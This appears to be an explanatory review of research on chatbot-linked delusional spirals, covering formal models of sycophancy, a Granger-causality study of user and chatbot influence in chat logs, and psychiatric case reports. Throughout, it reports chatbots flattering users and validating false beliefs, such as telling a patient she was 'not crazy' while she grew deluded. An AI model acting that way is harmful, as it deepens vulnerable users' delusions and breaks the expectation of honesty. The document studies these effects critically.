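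Chandra and colleagues correctly conclude that warned users remain vulnerable, but this can make the risk sound larger than it is. In the model, a warning removes nearly all the danger. The scale on the chart for warned users ends at about 1.5%, while the scale for trusting users ends at about 60%. Konigsberg found rates below 0.2% over 50 rounds. Some errors are unavoidable, because even a perfectly calibrated person who is 99% sure will be wrong about one time in a hundred. Chandra and colleagues argue that small rates still matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

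Warnings seem to work less well on real people. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiraling. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people noticed the sycophancy and accepted or even liked it. The ideal user cares only about the truth, so the model can't explain someone who recognizes flattery and wants more of it.

Konigsberg adds a second conversation, in which the user talks to a friend for ten rounds, and reports that warned users pass on 85% to 95% as much distortion as trusting ones. He measures distortion by how far the friend's average belief in the truth falls below what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. A warned user who learns nothing from a flattering chatbot, and stays 50% sure of the truth, lowers that average about as much as a mixture of users who are certain of the truth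 and users who are certain of the falsehood. Much of what he calls contagion is therefore the user's inability to pass on knowledge they never gained.

### How realistic is the model?

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* gives the most common objection, that a yes-or-no question and an idealized user are very different from real conversations. Chandra and colleagues argue that the idealization strengthens their case, because if a perfect reasoner can spiral, we shouldn't be surprised when ordinary people do.

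That argument is weak because the main simulated user reasons perfectly but starts from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. The user never reconsiders this, even after the chatbot has agreed with them 100 times in a row. A less logical person who gets bored, or who distrusts computers, would be safer. The simulated user also treats every reply as new evidence. ChatGPT reassured Brooks more than 50 times, but it wasn't reporting a new fact each time, and an ideal reasoner who understood this would have given the later reassurances very little weight.

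The user's initial belief matters even more. The simulated user starts out 50% confident in the falsehood, but hardly anyone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they have broken the world's encryption. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, a user who starts at 31% belief in the falsehood has about a 10% chance of a catastrophic spiral. At 23% the chance is about 3%, and at 12% it is less than 0.1%. Someone who doubts the false idea will usually say so, and the chatbot will agree with the doubt.

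The model therefore describes how a belief the user already finds plausible can harden, but not how an outlandish one starts. The model's chatbot only backs up the user's last statement, whereas in Brooks's account the chatbot made the grand claims while he was still doubtful. The theory of Augustin and colleagues, in which the chatbot adds new material, could help explain how outlandish beliefs start. A spiral can also proceed in small steps. Brooks first had to accept only that his remark about physics was insightful, and each later claim may have seemed plausible given the one before.

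The simulated user also has no source of information except the chatbot, but we can extend the arithmetic to include others. For a user who is convinced of the falsehood, each reply from a fully sycophantic chatbot multiplies the odds by 1.5. Facts from an impartial outside source are reassuring only 60% of the time, so it takes five of them, on average, to cancel one such reply. Occasional reading elsewhere therefore won't correct this user's belief, but a single piece of evidence could if it was about 130 times as likely under the truth as under the falsehood. Gemini's verdict may have been this strong for Brooks. The model assumes that the user weighs outside evidence fairly, whereas some people in spirals dismissed their families' concerns.

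Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, include both evidence and the user's liking for flattery in a model borrowed from physics. It tracks H, the logarithm of the odds that the user assigns to the delusional view. If the user has no natural leaning either way, and leaving evidence aside, H changes over time according to

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

The first term is the feedback from the chatbot. Its strength, a, is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user likes flattery. The second term pulls the user back toward an open mind, and r measures how readily they change their views without the chatbot. When H is small, sinh(H) is close to H, so the right-hand side is roughly (a − 2r)H. A slight leaning therefore fades if a is less than 2r, but if a is greater than 2r, it grows until the user settles into a firm belief on one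 side or the other. Because a is a product, it can fall below 2r if either the chatbot echoes the user less or the user likes flattery less.

In this model, strong enough evidence can pull a user out of the delusional state. This largely follows from Ghosh and colleagues' assumptions that good evidence pushes toward the truth and that the user gives it weight. But the evidence reaches the user through the chatbot. If the chatbot picks sources to match the user's belief, the evidence becomes part of the feedback and makes the delusional state harder to leave. The researchers did not fit the equation to any real conversations, so nobody knows which side of the threshold a typical user is on.

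Chandra and colleagues take a rough value of 50% to 70% for π from research that measured how often chatbots changed their answers to suit the user. But the model's results depend heavily on which of these changes should count. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite the same research for an overall rate of 58.2%, and add that the chatbots went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases. Some of the other changes may have corrected real mistakes. At π = 0.6 the tipping point is 57%, but at 0.147 there is none. The measured rates also come from medical and mathematical questions, and a chatbot may become more agreeable over a conversation of several weeks. Konigsberg lists the fixed π and the true-or-false belief as limitations of his own version.

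### An experiment with a number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths developed a separate mathematical account of flattery and tested it on people. In it, the user forms a hypothesis and the chatbot supplies examples that fit it, instead of examples from the world at large. A user who treats these examples as independent evidence grows more confident. Averaged over many users, however, beliefs get no closer to the truth, because the examples contain no information beyond what the users already believed. Chandra and colleagues' fully sycophantic chatbot likewise makes every user certain, though only half of them are right.

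In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. Over three rounds, each participant received more examples from one of five versions of GPT-5.1. The rule was that all the numbers must be even, but many people in such tasks guess something narrower, such as "increasing by 2." If the chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the guess looks right, although the example also fits the true rule. The example 2-8-14 would show that the guess is wrong.

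| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random examples that fit the true rule | 29.5% |
| Gave examples that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
| Gave examples that confirmed the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions beyond running the game | 5.9% |

Participants who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. Participants who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule as those with the ordinary chatbot. More people dropped out of the random condition before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition), but too few to account for such a large gap.

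In the most direct test of the effect of confirmation, contradicting people's guesses led to more discoveries than confirming them, 14.1% against 8.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ordinary chatbot's poor result may also have little to do with flattery, since a chatbot running a guessing game may offer 8-10-12 just because it is an obvious next example after 2-4-6. The experiment shows that unrepresentative examples can leave real people confident and wrong, as the theory predicts. However, it took the typical participant only about five minutes, and participants had no personal stake in whether the numbers were even.

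## Who kept the delusion going, the user or the chatbot?

In theory, a user's belief and a chatbot's agreement can strengthen each other. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta and colleagues looked for this feedback loop in real conversations. They posted the paper in April 2026, a month after the Stanford log study, and later revised it.

The analysis covers 390,447 messages from the same 19 people's chats, about 1,100 fewer than the log study covered. It classifies each message as delusional or not, using only two of the 28 codes, one for a user endorsing a delusion and one for a chatbot endorsing it. The researchers asked whether delusional messages from the user or the chatbot predicted more of them later, either from the same speaker or from the other, which makes four possible pathways.

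| Pathway | Whose delusional messages have influence | Whose later messages change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief reinforcement | The chatbot's | The user's |
| Belief mirroring | The user's | The chatbot's |
| Belief entrenchment | The user's | The user's |
| Self-consistency maintenance | The chatbot's | The chatbot's |

Under the theory of bidirectional belief amplification, chatbots must both mirror and reinforce users' beliefs. If they only mirrored them, users would be developing those beliefs on their own.

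### How the model works

For each message, the model predicts the log-odds that it will be delusional. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They are convenient here because separate influences simply add up. Each speaker has one equation:

log-odds that the user's message is delusional = α_H + β_CH × z_CH + β_HH × z_HH

log-odds that the chatbot's message is delusional = α_C + β_HC × z_HC + β_CC × z_CC

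H stands for the human user and C for the chatbot. In a pair of letters, the influence runs from the first to the second, so CH means from chatbot to user. The other symbols are as follows:

- α (alpha) is a speaker's baseline, the log-odds of a delusional message when nothing earlier in the conversation was delusional.
- z is a running total of earlier delusional messages along one pathway, in which older messages count for less.
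- β (beta) is the strength of the pathway, which converts the running total into log-odds.

The running total changes each time the influenced speaker takes a turn:

z(t) = e^(−λ) × (z(t − 1) + u(t))

The index t counts the influenced speaker's own messages, and z starts at 0 in every conversation. The term u(t) is the new input since that speaker's last message. For influence from the other speaker, u(t) is the number of delusional messages the other speaker has sent since then, usually 0 or 1. For self-influence, it is 1 if the speaker's own last message was delusional and 0 otherwise.

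The factor e^(−λ) shrinks the total at every turn, so a larger λ (lambda) makes a message's influence fade faster. Half of that influence is gone after 0.693/λ turns, which is the half-life.

For the chatbot's influence on itself, λ is 0.27 and the factor is 0.76. After one delusional reply, z is 0.76 at the next reply. If no more delusional replies follow, z falls to 0.58 and then 0.44 at the following two. But if the chatbot writes five delusional replies in a row, z reaches 2.39 at the sixth, because each reply adds to what remains of the earlier ones.

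In the model, each participant has their own baselines and strengths, drawn from a bell curve around a population mean. This limits how far the participant with 121,415 messages can shift the means. But the four values of λ are the same for everyone, so the half-lives mostly reflect the people with the longest logs.

### Did chatbots influence users at all?

The main test compares the full model with a version that has no influence from chatbot to user. Dropping that pathway removes three numbers: its average strength, how much the strength varies between people, and its λ. Mehta and colleagues then compared the two versions' log-likelihoods, which measure how well each one predicts the actual labels (higher is better):

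χ² = 2 × (−128,698.67 − (−130,192.91)) ≈ 2,988

If the chatbot's messages didn't help predict what the user would write next, a χ² with three degrees of freedom (one for each number removed) would exceed 7.8 only one time in 20. A value of 2,988 is far too large to be due to chance.

χ² grows with the amount of data, so it can be huge even when the effect is small. Averaged over about 181,000 user messages, the full model gives the correct label a probability only about 0.8% higher in relative terms, for example 85.7% instead of 85%. Most user messages are not delusional, and the user's own recent messages already help predict the ones that are, so the chatbot's messages add little.

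The result also depends on the rival model, in which the user's messages depend only on a fixed baseline and the user's own recent delusional messages. The test shows that these two factors don't fully explain the user's messages and that the chatbot's messages help explain them. It doesn't compare the chatbot's messages with other possible explanations, such as the topic of the conversation.

### How strong the influences were

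The table gives the revised estimates of strength and half-life. We used them to calculate the last four columns, which show how much one delusional message multiplies the odds of another at later turns.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Next turn | 2nd turn | 3rd turn | 5th turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring (user to chatbot) | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
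| Reinforcement (chatbot to user) | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Self-consistency (chatbot to itself) | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 | 1.38 |
| Entrenchment (user to themselves) | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 | 1.27 |

One delusional user message adds about 1.25 to the log-odds that the chatbot's next reply is delusional, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. Adding the full mirroring strength of 5.68 would multiply them by almost 300, but the update formula applies one step of decay before a message has any effect. Mirroring decays very fast, so that one step reduces the strength to 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or about 1.25.

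If nobody has written anything delusional so far, then at the population means, the chatbot's next reply has a 7% chance of being delusional and the user's next message has a 5% chance. A delusional message from the user raises the chatbot's chance to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the user's odds by 1.7, which raises the user's chance to only 8%.

Repetition has a much larger effect. Five delusional chatbot messages in a row add 1.25 × 2.39, or about 3, to the log-odds that the chatbot's next message is delusional. That multiplies the odds by about 20 and raises the chance from 7% to 60%, before counting anything the user has written. Five in a row from the user multiply the odds that the user's next message is delusional by about 10.

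According to Mehta and colleagues, users have a strong but short-lived influence on chatbots, and chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. The chatbot's influence overtakes the user's at the third turn, but by then both have nearly disappeared. The chatbot's raises the odds by 10% and the user's by 6%. Only users' influence on themselves and chatbots' influence on themselves last for more than a few turns.

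The researchers also suggest that people are "potent in the moment in instantiating a delusion." The mirroring estimate doesn't show this, because it measures how a chatbot responds to a delusional message, not who wrote the first one. The baselines are more relevant, and the chatbot's is slightly higher than the user's. However, the difference is within the margin of error, and a chatbot's longer replies have more chances to match the code. These estimates still give no evidence that users usually started the delusions.

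The researchers expected people to differ more than chatbots do, but the strength of reinforcement varied less between participants (a standard deviation of 0.62) than the strength of mirroring (2.39). Much of this gap arises because mirroring had a higher average. As a share of the mean, the standard deviation was 50% for reinforcement and 42% for mirroring. With only 19 participants, neither figure is precise.

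### Why the chatbot's own messages dominate

The strengths and half-lives describe the effect of a single message. To see which pathway mattered most overall, Mehta and colleagues calculated β × z at every point in the logs, which is how much the pathway was adding to the log-odds at that moment. These are the April results:

| Pathway | Average added log-odds | Share of messages with more than 0.5 added | Share with more than 2 added | Messages over which raised influence persisted |
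|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 1.08 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 17 |
| Entrenchment | 0.39 | 28.3% | 2.8% | 9 |
| Reinforcement | 0.38 | 30.2% | 0.8% | 8 |
| Mirroring | 0.25 | 12.5% | 3.5% | 5 |

The chatbot's influence on itself (revised average 1.09) was almost three times as large as any other influence. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier messages multiplied the odds that the message would be delusional by more than seven. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps turning after the push has stopped.

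It is less obvious why chatbots influenced themselves so much more than users did, because the two kinds of self-influence are similar message for message. The half-lives are 2.52 and 2.40 turns, with overlapping margins of error, and the strengths are 1.25 and 1.01. We can find the source of the gap with an approximation for long conversations:

average influence ≈ β × (average input per turn) / (e^λ − 1)

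For self-influence, the average input is the share of the speaker's messages that are delusional, which is 28.6% for chatbots and 15.3% for users. The formula gives about 1.15 for chatbots and 0.46 for users, close to the published averages. The chatbots' figure is 2.5 times as large, which is the product of three factors: 1.9 for more frequent delusional messages, 1.2 for greater strength and 1.1 for slower fading.

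So the chatbot's influence on itself outweighs the other influences mainly because chatbots wrote delusional messages almost twice as often as users did. This explanation is partly circular, since strong self-influence also produces more delusional messages. But the high rate may also have other causes, such as the length of chatbot replies. If the annotator flagged long replies more readily, that would have made self-influence look more important.

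By the model's estimates, the chatbot is more likely to continue a delusion without the user than the user is to continue it without the chatbot. If every message from both speakers has been delusional for a long time and the user then switches to ordinary messages, the chatbot's next reply still has an 86% chance of being delusional. That chance stays above 80% while its delusional replies continue. If the chatbot switches instead, the user's next message has a 60% chance of being delusional, and the chance levels off at about 50%. We calculated these figures from the population means, and participants varied widely around them.

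Mehta and colleagues think this persistence could help turn odd ideas into an illness. They cite 2004 research in which 11% of healthy adults scored higher on a measure of delusional ideas than the average psychiatric patient with psychotic symptoms. The patients differed in how preoccupied they were with the ideas, how firmly they believed them and how much distress they felt. A chatbot that keeps bringing up a belief could increase preoccupation and conviction. The study's labels measure neither, so it can't test this directly.

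### Is sycophancy to blame?

Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did much more to sustain delusions than sycophancy, the explanation given in most accounts of delusional spirals. They also found evidence of mirroring and reinforcement, both of which they count as aspects of sycophancy.

A chatbot trained not to agree with delusional messages could still continue a delusion from its own earlier replies. Developers also want chatbots to be consistent, since a chatbot that contradicts itself is confusing to use. The researchers call self-consistency a "double-edged sword" because it also preserves mistakes.

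However, sycophancy could still have been a major cause. A sycophantic reply may start the run that self-consistency then continues. The pathways also don't closely match what people usually mean by sycophancy. Mirroring covers only the chatbot's response to users' delusional messages, and it almost disappears after two turns. Suppose a user explains a theory of telepathy and then writes "go on" ten times. If the chatbot keeps praising the theory because the user clearly likes it, most people would call that sycophancy, but in the study's model nearly all of that praise counts as the chatbot's influence on itself.

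Reinforcement is an even worse match for sycophancy, because it measures how users respond to chatbots. A user could be unmoved by an extremely sycophantic chatbot or strongly influenced by one that never flattered anyone. The study therefore supports the claim that the chatbot's earlier replies matter a great deal, but it can't show how much of their effect came from a tendency to please the user.

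### What changed in the revision

The April version estimated the strength of mirroring at 2.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.16 to 8.31. This is a serious weakness because the interval includes zero and negative values, and negative values would mean that a delusional user message made a delusional reply less likely. Yet the April text stated that all four intervals excluded zero.

The revised estimate of mirroring's strength is 5.68, with an interval from 4.35 to 7.01, so it is now clearly above zero. One delusional user message multiplied the odds of a delusional next reply by about 1.8 in the April estimates and 3.5 in the revised ones.

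| Estimate | April version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| χ² for chatbot-to-user influence | 3,008 | 2,988 |
| Mirroring strength | 2.57 (−3.16 to 8.31) | 5.68 (4.35 to 7.01) |
| Reinforcement strength | 1.27 (0.98 to 1.55) | 1.25 (0.88 to 1.61) |
| Self-consistency strength | 1.24 (1.06 to 1.41) | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.44) |
| Entrenchment strength | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.22) | 1.01 (0.78 to 1.25) |
| λ for reinforcement | 0.87 (0.85 to 0.89) | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.96) |

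The other strengths barely changed, but some of the margins of error grew. The interval for the λ of reinforcement is now five times as wide, so the April version made the half-life look much more certain than it was. In April, Mehta and colleagues wrote that chatbots influenced themselves more strongly than users influenced themselves, but they now describe the momentary strengths as comparable.

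The overall pattern held. Users have a strong, brief effect on chatbots, chatbots have a weaker effect on users that fades more slowly, and chatbots' influence on themselves is the largest on average. This is reassuring about the calculations, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both versions use the same people and messages and any problem with the data would affect both.

### Can prediction show influence?

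The study relies on Granger causality, which Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if using both series' past predicts the second better than using the second's past alone. Here, chatbot messages Granger-cause user messages because they help predict which user messages will be delusional, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

*Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) lists two assumptions behind the method. An effect can't come before its cause, and the cause must contain information about the effect that isn't available elsewhere. The order of chat messages is clear, so the first assumption is safe. The second fails if something outside the data drives both series, which a test of those two series alone can't detect. Granger himself warned about this problem,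 according to *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015).

The topic of a conversation could affect how often both speakers send delusional messages. Suppose a user spends a quarter of their messages on a pet theory and the rest on ordinary matters, and that neither speaker influences the other. When they discuss the theory, 50% of the user's messages and 90% of the chatbot's are delusional. The rest of the time, the rates are 4% and 8%. Overall, 15.5% of the user's messages and 28.5% of the chatbot's would be delusional, which is close to the real rates.

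Suppose the user's last message was not delusional. If the chatbot's reply is delusional, the user's next message has a 34% chance of being delusional, as long as the topic stays the same. If the reply is not delusional, the chance is 5%. A Granger test with a lag of one message would indicate that the chatbot strongly influences the user, although we built the example to have no such influence. The chatbot's reply helps predict the user's next message only because it indicates the topic.

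The actual model uses messages from further back, which provide more information about the topic and should reduce the false effect. But it gives each participant a single baseline, α, for all their conversations. If the same person wrote a thread about faster-than-light travel and another about a cover letter, both start from the same α, so the model attributes the difference between them to influence. This could partly explain why the chatbot's self-influence persists for so long. Only 1% of a single message's effect remains after 17 turns, so persistence over 17 messages must come from clusters of delusional messages, which would occur if topics lasted a long time.

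Mirroring could also make the chatbot look more influential than it was. Users often write short messages, and a convinced user might send only "yes, keep going." The chatbot then spells out the belief in several paragraphs. Because the annotator sees a clear delusion only in the reply, the reply is a better record of the user's belief than the user's own message. It would therefore help predict the user's next message even if the chatbot had not affected what the user believed.

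Researchers can remove the effect of a common cause they can measure by adding it to both of the models they are comparing. Mehta and colleagues could give each conversation its own baseline, or use the code for metaphysical themes as a rough measure of topic. But this might also remove real influence. In the case of "Stillness Wave Theory," the chatbot introduced the topic. If a chatbot changes the subject and the new subject leads the user into a delusion, the topic is part of how the chatbot influenced the user. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) makes the same general distinction between hidden variables that are common causes and ones that lie on the path from cause to effect.

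Some more advanced methods can flag a link as possibly due to a hidden cause, but they can't identify that cause. Another method repeats the test with the data in reverse time order, but it can't rule out a hidden common cause.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that Granger causality is vulnerable to hidden common causes and to errors in the form of the model, and that dependence over time is necessary but not sufficient for a causal effect. They argue that the ideal experiment, deliberately varying how a chatbot treats people at risk of delusions, would be unethical, and that evidence about timing is better than correlations that ignore it.

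That is a reasonable defense of the method, but some of their wording is stronger than it justifies. In the results, they write that the comparison supports the hypothesis that chatbots influence humans, "thus instantiating feedback loops." The summary on Mehta and colleagues' project page is more careful. There, the evidence is described as "consistent with feedback loops."

The ethical obstacle applies mainly to studying how chatbots influence users. Researchers can test what influences a chatbot without putting anyone at risk, by replaying old conversations to it with changes. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues varied how much of the earlier conversation they gave GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's newer models. Each additional 100 messages raised the model's rate of delusional behavior by about four percentage points, even after they controlled for the share of earlier chatbot messages that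 already showed it.

This experiment confirms that the earlier conversation affects what a chatbot writes. It can't separate mirroring from self-consistency, because the added text came from both speakers. It also suggests that something in a long conversation makes further delusional replies more likely, and that counting delusional messages doesn't capture it.

The evidence is strongest for the two pathways that end at the chatbot, because a chatbot's output depends on the preceding text by design and experiments can measure the effect. The chatbot's influence on the user matters most for the question of harm, but the study's only evidence for it is the pattern of predictions.

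### The labels may contain some of the influence

The annotator saw each message along with the three before it. If the user and chatbot took turns, the annotator could therefore see the chatbot's two latest replies while deciding whether the user was being delusional.

Suppose a chatbot proposes an experiment in telepathy and the user answers, "OK, ready when you are." Whether the reply counts as delusional depends almost entirely on the chatbot's message. Under the codebook, the annotator must also include "references to prior delusional beliefs," which encourages it to carry a label forward from earlier messages. If the annotator did this too readily, a delusional chatbot message would make the next user message more likely to get the label, and this would appear in the model as the chatbot's influence on the user.

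The influences between the speakers fade quickly. By the revised estimates, 82% of reinforcement and 95% of mirroring occur within two turns, which is as far back as the annotator could see. This objection applies less to self-influence, because the annotator could see only one earlier message by the same speaker, and only about a quarter of self-influence occurs within one turn.

Moore and colleagues instructed the log study's annotator to judge the message itself and to use earlier messages "only to disambiguate meaning when necessary." Context also makes many labels more accurate, since a user who agrees to a telepathy experiment may well believe in telepathy. But comparing the annotator's labels with those of human raters can't show whether the instruction worked, because the humans saw the same three messages. A better check would be to remove the earlier messages, or replace them with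 harmless ones, and see how many labels change.

Random labeling mistakes usually make an influence look weaker than it is. But mislabeling the user's own messages could also make the chatbot's reinforcement look stronger, because some of the user's influence would be attributed to the chatbot. We can't tell which effect is larger without better labels.

### Every conversation starts from zero

The model resets all its running totals at the start of each conversation, even though people keep their beliefs when they open a new chat. When a user pasted a description of "their" chatbot into a new conversation, the earlier conversation still affected the new one, but the model doesn't account for that effect.

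The statistical model makes it hard to compare users with chatbots. A belief that a user holds steadily for months raises that user's baseline, α, and isn't counted as entrenchment. The half-life of 2.4 turns measures how long one delusional message makes another more likely, not how long a belief lasts. A chatbot without a memory feature has nothing comparable to a lasting belief outside the text. The finding that chatbots influenced themselves more than users did is therefore about what each side wrote, and it probably understates how much the users' own beliefs kept the conversations going.

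The resets may also hide some of the chatbot's persistence, since ChatGPT's memory feature can carry material between conversations. When Moore and colleagues replayed excerpts from the logs to GPT-4o, 50.3% of its scored replies showed delusional behavior, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. They expected the rate to drop because they had picked the excerpts for their harmful original replies. They also suggest that the original chatbots may have had information the replay lacked, including memories of other conversations.

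### What would have happened if the chatbot had objected?

The model sorts a chatbot's messages into delusional and not delusional. A recipe, a corrected paragraph and an explanation of why a theory is wrong all count as not delusional. The estimate for reinforcement therefore compares delusional replies with all other replies in the logs, and it can't show how users responded when a chatbot disagreed with them.

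In the imagined conversation where the chatbot stops, the model estimates the user's chance of continuing at about 50%. That estimate applies to a chatbot that changes the subject or writes something ordinary, so it doesn't show how users would respond to one that challenges their beliefs. A challenged user might give up the belief, as Brooks did after Gemini's verdict, but might also hold on to it more firmly or switch to a chatbot that agrees.

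Mehta and colleagues note that a chatbot's encouragement doesn't prove that it made a user more deluded than a different reply would have, and that contradicting a delusion, the seemingly obvious alternative, often doesn't work. The study has no code for chatbot messages that question a false belief. With such a code, researchers could find replies in the same logs that challenged a delusion and see what the user wrote next.

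## Would these users have become deluded without the chatbot?

The Stanford logs record what users and chatbots wrote to each other, but not what the same people would have come to believe without a chatbot. They might have stayed well, or they might have become deluded anyway, perhaps about something else. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbots may have had little or no effect, and that users' delusions might have developed in much the same way without them.

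### The case that the chatbot made little difference

Delusions involved technology long before chatbots existed. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that patients in different decades have believed that the radio, the television or an online platform was sending them personal messages. The more natural explanation is that the illness came first and the patient drew on whatever technology was available, not that television causes psychosis. On this view, someone who would once have believed that a newsreader was sending them secret messages now believes that ChatGPT is. Carlbring and Andersson call AI psychosis "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology."

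People who are becoming ill may also seek out chatbots. Early psychosis is confusing, and the psychologist Julia Sheffield describes people in it as "hungry for answers" in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). People in a first episode often ask search engines about their strange perceptions, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They can easily ask a chatbot instead. A relative who later finds weeks of intense conversation followed by a breakdown will probably blame the conversation, even if the illness caused both.

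Some overlap between chatbot use and psychosis will happen by chance. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). If 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, which is close to common estimates, about 225,000 of those users would do so annually even if ChatGPT were harmless. Many of them would have discussed their mental health with a chatbot, since surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of people do. The Human Line Project had documented 240 cases by November 2025, about a thousandth of 225,000.

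The 19 people in the Stanford study aren't evidence against this argument, because the study included only people who reported harm and whose logs showed delusions. Even if chatbots protected most people from delusions, everyone in such a sample would still have become deluded.

However, Carlbring and Andersson concede an obvious weakness in the comparison with television, which is that books and films do not converse. Unlike a chatbot, a newsreader cannot tell a viewer that he is right about the secret messages or suggest what they might mean. Their commentary also presents no new patient data, so it shows only that the chatbot could be incidental.

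The argument also tends to rest on the assumption that a vulnerable person was certain to fall ill. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* uses the stress-vulnerability model, in which psychosis results from a predisposition combined with stress, and treats the chatbot as a new source of stress. A person could have such a predisposition all their life without becoming psychotic. Evidence that a user was vulnerable therefore doesn't show that the delusion would have developed without the chatbot.

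### A woman looking for her dead brother

The best-documented clinical case comes from *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), written by four psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who had access to the patient's chat logs. The patient, whom they call Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional with a history of depression, anxiety and ADHD, but she had never been psychotic or manic. She had also worked with language models and understood how they function.

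Ms. A began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep while on call. She asked it for help with everyday matters, and she also asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During a second sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy."

ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of his online life and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later, she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing she could communicate with him. Her delusions went away with antipsychotic medication, and she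 went home after seven days.

Three months later, she became deluded again. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, and she had just slept badly while traveling. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate." This time, the delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

Pierre and colleagues take Ms. A's relapse as support for the view that the chatbot was incidental. The support is weaker than it seems, because she had already had one psychosis, had stopped the drug that treated it, and returned to the same belief about her brother. The relapse shows that she could become deluded without much encouragement after the first episode, but not that she would have done so before it.

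The first episode is also hard to interpret. Sleep loss, a prescribed stimulant, a mood disorder and what she described as a tendency toward magical thinking could each have contributed. The psychiatrists nevertheless conclude from the logs that the chatbot played a "facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions, unlike a television that a patient only has delusions about. She spent the second sleepless night talking to the chatbot, so it may also have contributed by being always available and keeping her awake, which could happen even if all its replies were sensible.

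In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, the clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause, but thought it was one of several factors that affected how the patient behaved and engaged with treatment. Neither case can be compared with what would have happened without the chatbot, so both depend on the clinicians' judgment.

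### Psychiatric records from Denmark

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who predicted chatbot delusions in 2023, later looked for them in medical records with two colleagues, Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. They searched more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on nearly 54,000 patients of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). The search terms were "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings, such as "ChatGBT."

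The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, 11 of them through worsened delusions. Others had worse suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or mania. The team also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

Only about one patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot. Far more must have used one, but staff did not routinely ask. Østergaard says the study shows "the tip of the iceberg," which is probably true of the number of harmed patients. But the notes may also overrepresent harm, since a doctor is more likely to record that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's delusion than that it suggested a recipe. The figure of 38 out of 126 patients therefore doesn't imply that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them.

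The number of harmful cases rose over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. The researchers emphasize that the study does not show a direct causal link. The patients were already in psychiatric care, so the study is more relevant to whether chatbots worsen an illness than to whether they cause one in a healthy person.

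### First episodes at an American hospital

A similar study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee did record how many patients were psychotic for the first time. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, looking for AI-related keywords in notes from December 2022 to April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Reading the notes narrowed these to 73 patients, whom they sorted into three groups.

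| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis ("AI psychosis") | AI featured in a delusion, with no documented chatbot use | Neutral chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospitalization | 16 (57%) | 22 (79%) | 14 (82%) |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |

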